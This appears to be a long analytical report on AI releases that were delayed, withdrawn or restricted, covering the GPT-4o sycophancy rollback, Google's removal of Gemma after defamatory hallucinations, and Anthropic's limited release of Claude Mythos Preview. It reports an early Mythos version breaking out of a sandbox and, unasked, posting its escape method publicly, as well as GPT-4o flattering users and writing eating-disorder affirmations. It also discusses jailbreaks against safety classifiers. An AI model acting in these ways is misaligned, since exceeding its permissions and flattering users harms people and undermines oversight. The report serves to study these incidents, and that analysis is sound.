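A developer would have to compare the version it nearly released with the one it did release to show that postponing a launch made a model safer. Both versions would need the same tests, using prompts kept out of the retraining and preferably run by outsiders. OpenAI had both versions of GPT-4 and could have published such a comparison, but its headline figures compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 instead. The paired answers make it very likely that GPT-4 became safer for ordinary users during the delay. They don't show by how much, or how much of the improvement would have withstood determined attempts to get around it.

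For gpt-oss, a higher refusal rate would prove little, because attackers can train refusals away. Comparing fine-tuned copies of the July and August versions would be more useful, because it would show whether the later one was harder to make dangerous. Wallace and colleagues tested only one near-final version, so their study is evidence that releasing gpt-oss was reasonable, but not that the extra three weeks improved it. A test like theirs is still worth waiting for if a bad result can stop the launch, as poor results on alignment tests stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

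Evaluating Anthropic's reason for holding back Claude requires a different kind of evidence, since even a perfectly safe chatbot could have started a race. The best evidence would be dated plans from OpenAI and Google showing when they intended to launch their own chatbots and whether they changed those dates because of Anthropic. So far the public has only the recollections of four unnamed people, who say OpenAI moved a launch forward.

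## Two withdrawals in 2025: a GPT-4o update and Google's Gemma

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, but none of them measured its worst fault, a tendency to flatter users and endorse harmful ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Six months later, Google removed its model Gemma from a website after a US senator complained that it had generated a false criminal allegation about her. OpenAI could return every ChatGPT user to an older version of GPT-4o, but Google could not fully withdraw Gemma because people had already downloaded the weights.

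### Four days of flattery

AI researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

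OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not estimate how many had received harmful answers.

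### How user ratings changed the model

In that first account, posted on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It explained the mechanism three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several *reward signals* score each answer on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

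The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish its weightings, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 9 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins:

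frank: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0
flattering: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

With the main signal weighted at 70%, the frank answer still scores higher, 7.5 to 6.9, but at 60% it scores lower, 7.0 to 7.2, and training starts to strengthen flattery. Two changes that each took ten points from the main signal would therefore look harmless when tested separately but cause trouble when combined. OpenAI described much the same pattern, saying that each adjustment had looked beneficial when tested individually.

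The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of a user. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery, according to Fortune (2025). His claim is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a prompt can strengthen or weaken a habit a model acquired in training. But OpenAI replaced the whole model after changing the prompt, so it evidently did not think new instructions were enough.

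### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. They were poorly suited to cases where a well-meaning user wants encouragement for a bad idea.

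OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The test compared users' ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how they used the model. Users seemed to like the update. But the new reward signal had trained the model to earn this kind of approval, so the A/B test was likely to repeat the mistake.

The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them thought the update "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported, although the company had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

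Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the behaviour clearly contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The Spec has a section against sycophancy, but OpenAI had not made compliance with it a condition of launch.

### New rules for launches

In its second account OpenAI promised several changes:

| Part of the process | In April 2025 | After the rollback |
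|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality | Less formal review than for other safety risks | Problems can block a launch, even when A/B results are good |
| Sycophancy tests | Not part of the launch process | Part of the launch process |
| Expert testers' impressions | Outweighed by users' approval | More weight in the final decision |
| Trials with users | A small A/B test | In some cases, also an "alpha" phase for volunteers who give direct feedback |
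| Announcements | No advance notice of an update OpenAI considered subtle | Notice of subtle updates too, with their known limitations |

The first promise is the most important, because it would have allowed OpenAI to stop the April update on the testers' doubts alone. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI did not specify how serious a doubt must be to block a launch and still makes the decision itself. In 2026, OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests, which is at least consistent with the promise.

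### Lawsuits and loyal users

The published conversations show what the April version would write, but not how many people acted on its advice. The more serious allegations concern GPT-4o in general.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. In July 2026, Digitalic's *Sycophancy* reported that the suit was bringing chatbot sycophancy before a jury, and cited a study in *Science* that measured the harm sycophancy does. Such research can make the family's claim more plausible, but it cannot establish what caused Raine's death.

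Two legal groups filed seven more suits in California on 6 November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and was reviewing them, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records alleged corporate wrongdoing. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. If the plaintiffs are right, the rollback removed only an extreme version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI replaced it with an earlier one.

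More suits followed in 2026. A mother blamed the chatbot's design for her daughter's suicide, as reported in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These cases are not all evidence about GPT-4o, since ChatGPT has run on many models. A complaint also gives only one side's account, and even a complete record of the conversations would not show whether they caused the harm.

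When OpenAI announced later in 2025 that it would remove popular older models from ChatGPT, many users objected, and Altman brought GPT-4o back. VentureBeat reported that he was still answering questions about its future that autumn. Users may have had good reasons to prefer the model, but their loyalty is weak evidence that it was safe, because the A/B test had already shown that people can like a model that is bad for them.

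### Senator Blackburn's complaint about Gemma

Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google, some small enough to run on a phone. In October 2025 people could download the weights, use Gemma through an API or try it in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. AI Studio required users to declare that they were developers, but it was easier for beginners to use than Google's professional platform.

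At a Senate hearing on 29 October, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained that Gemma had falsely linked the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child rape and had claimed that she defended him. Markham Erickson, a Google vice-president, replied that hallucinations were a known problem and that the company was working hard to reduce them.

The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about a second example. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma answered that a state trooper had accused her of non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. There was no such accusation, and her campaign was in 1998. Gemma also supplied links to supposed news articles, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories. Blackburn called the answer "an act of defamation" and demanded that Google explain how it happened, what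 safeguards failed and how the company would remove the false material. She wrote that Google should "shut [the model] down" until the company could control it.

Gemma's answer resembles the references that Meta's Galactica invented. A small model without a search tool has little information about most politicians, and asking it about an accusation probably makes it more likely to produce one. Blackburn's two examples are too few to establish the consistent pattern of bias against conservatives that she saw. To test for bias, someone would have to ask Gemma the same question about many politicians from both parties and compare how often it invented an allegation.

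### What Google removed and what it left

Google announced on 31 October that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. It wrote on X that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions and that it "never intended this to be a consumer tool". eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* reports that Google acknowledged hallucination was a challenge across the industry but did not mention Blackburn. Google described Gemma as "built specifically for the developer and research community" in a statement quoted in Nusca's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025).

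Gemma remained available through the API and for download. Blackburn objected to this in a second letter, published in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). By her account, Google had replied that hallucinations were unavoidable in language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was a sufficient remedy, and had acknowledged that developers were already using the weights in hundreds of applications. Blackburn concluded that Google had not contained the model. She was right about the weights, since people who had copies could keep using and sharing them, as with Microsoft's WizardLM-2.

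She also argued, less convincingly, that Google could have prevented the problem, citing as proof that Gemini, its main chatbot, did not invent an allegation when asked the same question. Her example suggests that a better model or better safeguards can reduce such errors. But it was a single question, and Google had known about it for weeks, so the company might have corrected Gemini's answer to that question specifically.

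OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o update for all users in about a day, although it could not undo advice that people had already followed. Google could not fix the copies of Gemma that people had downloaded, or see what those copies generated about Blackburn.

### Defamation in court

Starbuck was already suing Google when it removed Gemma. His complaint, filed in Delaware on 22 October 2025, listed 22 false statements, including accusations of sexual assault, that he attributed to Google's AI tools, Gemma among them. He had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal (2026).

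Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Judge Meghan Adams let the case continue on 24 July 2026. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual claims as true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so her opinion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), did not find Google liable.

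To win, a public figure must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the people responsible for a statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is awkward to apply to a chatbot, because no employee wrote the sentences. Starbuck therefore relies partly on written warnings that he says Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams accepted that Google's failure to act on the warnings might be evidence of malice.

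Starbuck also relies on an answer from Google's AI that allegedly confirmed an engineered bias against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this unusual theory. The answer is poor evidence, because a chatbot that generates false claims about Starbuck can also generate them about Google. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

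In May 2025, OpenAI had won a Georgia defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly by proving it had warned users about false answers. Google says it gives similar warnings, but Adams had no evidence yet of what Google's users had seen.

Her ruling gives companies a legal reason to pull or at least correct a model once somebody complains, since a false statement after a warning is easier to call reckless. In its arguments for dismissal, Google did not raise the question of who is responsible for a statement generated by a downloaded copy, which may be the most important question in the case for open-weight models such as Gemma.

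### Safety, law or product?

OpenAI rolled back the update for both product and safety reasons. In its first account, it wrote mostly about ChatGPT's default personality and the discomfort that flattery could cause. In its second, it also mentioned mental health, emotional dependence and risky behaviour. Little evidence points to a legal motive, since Raine's parents did not sue until four months later. The rollback was also easy, because OpenAI had an older version ready and ChatGPT stayed online throughout.

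Google said it removed Gemma because non-developers were using a tool meant for developers. The timing suggests that political pressure mattered more. According to Starbuck, Google had received legal notices in the summer, and he sued it on 22 October, but it removed Gemma only after a senator's letter. The notices may not have mentioned Gemma, so legal risk could still have played a part.

Safety can partly explain Google's choice, because developers can add a search tool or filter and check a model's answers before the public sees them. Like the closure of the Galactica demo, the removal protected casual visitors, but it did not protect people about whom other copies of the model might invent crimes.

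Google was offering Gemma in AI Studio again by 2 April 2026, when it launched a new generation there (9to5Google, 2026), so the absence lasted five months at most. Google's *Gemma 4* advertised better reasoning and reported more than 400 million downloads of the Gemma family. It did not mention the removal or report any test of how often the new models invent allegations about real people.

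## Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose existence had leaked in March, but declined to offer it to the public because it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. OpenAI had withdrawn its GPT-4o update, and Google had removed Gemma from a website, because those models behaved badly. Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before criminals had a similar tool.

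On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. Three days later, a US government order led the company to switch Fable 5 off for everyone until 1 July.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, for example to crash a computer or take control of it. An *exploit* is code that does so. Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's researchers were most worried that it could combine several flaws into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng,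 Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave this as one of the main reasons for limiting access.

In Anthropic's basic test, researchers put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

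Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), but Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to exploit.

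Comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, are stronger evidence. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects, researchers used a five-step scale to grade the worst failure each model could cause. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, which means control over what the program does next, in ten cases.

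Anthropic gave some caveats to the Firefox result in the model's *System Card* (2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally contains an attack. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When the researchers removed those two, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models.

Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Their success matters more for misuse than the benchmark scores, because skilled attackers could already write exploits but most other people could not. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The skill had come with general improvements in programming and reasoning, which other companies were also pursuing.

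Outsiders could check little of this in April because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic could not responsibly describe the rest. It published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from its unpublished reports. Once a report is public, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that Anthropic has not altered the text since April. A matching hash does not prove that the flaw was serious.

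### What the UK government's testers found

The best independent evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, the kind OpenAI had used to train gpt-oss for hacking. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

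The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym, 1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
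| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Control of an open-source program | 0 cases | 10 cases |
| Average steps completed in the UK network simulation | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access, but that it was unclear whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

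A newer version did better a month later, finishing the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Anthropic had kept improving the model while it was unavailable to the public, so the failure in April was a poor guide to what it would soon be able to do.

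Other outside testers, whom Anthropic did not name, found similar limits in an early version. It completed a corporate attack that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours, but it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

### A decision the safety framework did not require

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model, as the company stated in a footnote to the system card. Under the policy, it assessed the risks of known and new chemical and biological weapons, of a misaligned model, and of AI that greatly speeds up research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It reported its findings on hacking in a separate chapter.

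The decision was therefore voluntary, as OpenAI's had been with GPT-2, when no such frameworks existed. This reflects well on Anthropic's judgement, but it is a weakness in the policy, because future management could release an equally capable hacking model without violating the policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, sets thresholds for hacking.

Anthropic gave its employees an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. For the first time, the company had spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, because it feared damage to its own systems.

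Some later incidents justified that concern. In one test, a researcher's simulated user told an early version of the model to try to break out of a locked-down computer and send the researcher a message. The model broke out and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic called the final version its best-aligned model so far but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, since rare mistakes by a very capable model can do more harm. It rated that risk very low. Anthropic attributed its decision "largely" to the model's hacking skills, so misalignment was at most a secondary reason.

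### Project Glasswing and the head start

Anthropic called its restricted-access programme Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and Amazon Web Services, the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

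Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. They reached it through an API, so the weights stayed with Anthropic and the cloud companies that hosted it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Classifiers monitored the partners' requests for misuse but did not block them, because a defender testing a system often needs to do what an attacker would do.

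On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including energy, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. A model that finds a software flaw can help an attacker exploit it or a defender fix it. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaw and users have installed the update, attackers can no longer use the flaw, whatever model they have.

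Carlini and colleagues compared models like Mythos Preview to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers are now a standard tool of defence, though people once worried they would help attackers. The researchers expected AI to favour defenders in the long run too, but thought attackers might gain more in the short run if AI companies released such models carelessly.

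The weak point in this argument is that repairs take time. The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly. If Anthropic reported a flaw on the day it announced the model, the 90 days ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after it released Fable 5. Users then have to install the fix, and some never do. The 63 days between the announcement and the release were too short for this whole process, so protection depended heavily on Fable 5's safeguards.

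### How many flaws defenders fixed

Partners working on their own software made the fastest progress. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

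By October the totals were much larger. Anthropic put the number of verified vulnerabilities found through Glasswing between April and July at 129,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Its own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. The Glasswing figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic guessed that the true impact was at least five times higher. The totals include flaws whether or not they were fixed, and outsiders cannot check the partners' answers.

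The record for open-source software is more public and less impressive. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and Anthropic had to check each finding before reporting it. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws | Fixed, in Anthropic's public ledger | Fixed, in Anthropic's wider count |
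|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 | 421 |
| November | 37,966 | 217 | 629 |

Anthropic's critics noticed that the two counts of fixes differ. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared them in September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he suspected that Anthropic had produced the ledger partly with AI and had not reviewed it enough. The November figure of 629 appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

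In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". This comparison is too harsh, because most of the findings were unchecked output from the model, and maintainers cannot fix a flaw nobody has reported to them. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws by then. If maintainers had fixed 629 of those, the share was about 12%, which is still low after seven months but about 20 times the share implied by VulnCheck's comparison.

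Checking the candidate vulnerabilities was the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reported that 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates outside reviewers had examined by 2 November were valid. That 94% rate makes it likely that most of the unchecked candidates are real flaws too, unless Anthropic sent the most promising ones for review first.

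Some real flaws are minor. In Anthropic's first sample of 198 reports, hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. But in later figures, Garrity found that among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers' ratings are probably more accurate because maintainers know how people use their software, though they also have a reason to play down its flaws.

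The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience. They rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new opt-in scanning service as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

VulnCheck had also found only two cases in which attackers used a flaw credited to Anthropic, out of 442 that it tracked. It took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would also leave attackers few flaws to use, so the figure is consistent with either explanation.

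### Publicity, computing power and chosen firms

As with GPT-2, critics suspected a publicity stunt. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and complained that Anthropic released too few details for others to check.

Anthropic also had more to gain from publicity than OpenAI had in 2019, because it was about to ask investors for money and a model too powerful to sell is good advertising. *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (9to5Mac, 2026) reports that the company made its plans to sell shares public on 1 June, a day before it expanded Glasswing. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at about $2 trillion when the shares began trading in November.

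The timing shows that Anthropic had a motive, but not that it invented the danger. The UK institute, which was not selling shares, tested the model itself. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argued that OpenAI had acted on a general fear of what a text generator might do when it withheld GPT-2, whereas Anthropic was worried about attacks on almost all the world's software. Anthropic had also published far more evidence for its fear. The publicity objection is more convincing against the size of the claims, such as "thousands" of serious flaws that outsiders could not inspect, than against the decision to limit access.

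Limited computing power could be another unstated reason. Anthropic charged partners two and a half times what it later charged for Fable 5, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Serving it to millions of people might have strained the company's computing capacity. But a company short of capacity can raise prices or cap each customer's use without calling its product dangerous. Only Anthropic's internal capacity figures could settle the question.

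Glasswing also gave an advantage to a few firms chosen by Anthropic. Some of the richest companies in the world could search their products for flaws with a tool that smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic replied that its partners maintain software that billions of people depend on, so their repairs protect others too. This is true of repairs to an operating system or a browser, but they do not fix flaws in a small firm's or hospital's own software. The June expansion only partly reduced this problem.

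Anthropic held the most power. Mowshowitz pointed out that it could in theory have used the exploits itself. The company suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such work, but in October it was still deciding who got access.

### Could weaker models have found the same flaws?

Withholding Mythos Preview would have protected nobody if models already on the market could find vulnerabilities just as well. Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at this.

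flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), a critical briefing for company boards, describes a test of two open-weight models by a researcher called clearbluejar. They produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75, and two of these matched flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. The briefing advised companies not to pay extra for Mythos until somebody had verified Anthropic's claims independently.

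Anthropic largely conceded the point about discovery. In its May update, it wrote that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, and that customers had used Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks. The open-weight test is also easier than finding an unknown flaw, which means searching a whole program without knowing whether it contains one. Anthropic had already publicised the two flaws used in the test, so a tester could know where to look.

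More importantly, the open models matched Mythos Preview only in finding flaws. Anthropic's main worry was exploitation, and Mythos Preview was far better at that than Anthropic's own earlier model, at least. A criminal with an open model in April 2026 could probably have found some of the same flaws but would have needed more skill to exploit them. The objection therefore weakens Anthropic's claims about finding flaws much more than its reason for withholding the model.

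### The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released two such models 18 days later.

Claude Fable 5 was for the public. Safeguard classifiers screened requests and passed risky ones, such as requests for help with an attack, to an older, less capable model instead of refusing them outright. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not designed to be "safe for general use", went to approved users, at first through Glasswing. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic warned that its precautions were imperfect.

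Anthropic was probably close to finishing the safeguards when it wrote the update, though they may have improved a great deal in those 18 days. In April it had already planned to try out new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first, and on 2 June it promised a general release within weeks.

Classifiers like these also hinder legitimate security work, because a request to test a system looks much the same whoever makes it. Anthropic responded by vetting customers, and since 6 October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its models. Former Glasswing partners moved to the level with the fewest safeguards.

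The Hacker News reported a test of these levels in which Claude Opus 5.5 was given 50 simulated attack tasks. For customers without approval, the classifiers blocked every task at the first request. At the most restrictive approved level, which is for defensive work, they blocked 46. At the middle level, for teams authorised to test systems by attacking them, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards.

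The classifiers evidently stop people who ask directly, but the test does not show how well they work against someone who spends weeks looking for a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests so that the safeguards fail. The results also mean that an attacker who is approved by posing as a testing firm has the model's full hacking ability, so much of the protection now depends on how well Anthropic checks its applicants.

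### Eighteen days of export controls

On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic Halts Foreign Accesss To Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (Ranasinghe, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

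Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. The company presumably had no quick way to establish every user's nationality. The order therefore also cut off American users and the security teams using Mythos 5 to protect their systems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

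The government was worried about jailbreaks. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised concerns that people could get around the models' safeguards. Amazon was an unusual critic because its cloud division was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Mythos Preview.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or share them with foreigners in the United States. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

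Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune reported. His phrase is too vague to show what officials had asked for or how they judged that Anthropic had done enough. Whether the pause protected people or mostly inconvenienced customers depends on how serious the jailbreaks were. If they were serious, Anthropic had released Fable 5 too early.

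Federal officials also influenced the release of a rival model, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited access to at first because they had asked it to. OpenAI had decided alone how to release GPT-2 in 2019, but by the summer of 2026 a US developer with a strong hacking model also had to consider the federal government's wishes.

### When other models caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the first rival with evidence of comparable skill. The UK institute had tested it by 13 May, 36 days after Anthropic's announcement. In February, the institute had estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview "substantially exceeded" that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5.

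By a stricter standard, the comparable model is GPT-6 Astra, which reached the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's framework and came out on 3 September, 149 days after Anthropic's announcement. Another developer therefore had a comparable model between about five weeks and five months after the announcement, depending on the standard.

OpenAI and Anthropic can both screen requests, so a comparable open-weight model would be more useful to an attacker. The most likely candidate is GLM-5.3, from a Chinese series of open-weight models. By mid-November Anthropic had published an article on GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced hacking skills. This suggests that Anthropic took the model seriously, but not that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. If it does, open-weight models caught up in about seven months or less.

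Anthropic is preparing for attackers with better tools by publishing software flaws sooner. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) announced that maintainers would get 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027, and 45 days for other flaws. The shorter wait gives attackers less time to find a flaw before it is made public, but it will also put more pressure on volunteer maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic to send fewer reports.

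## GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay of November 2026

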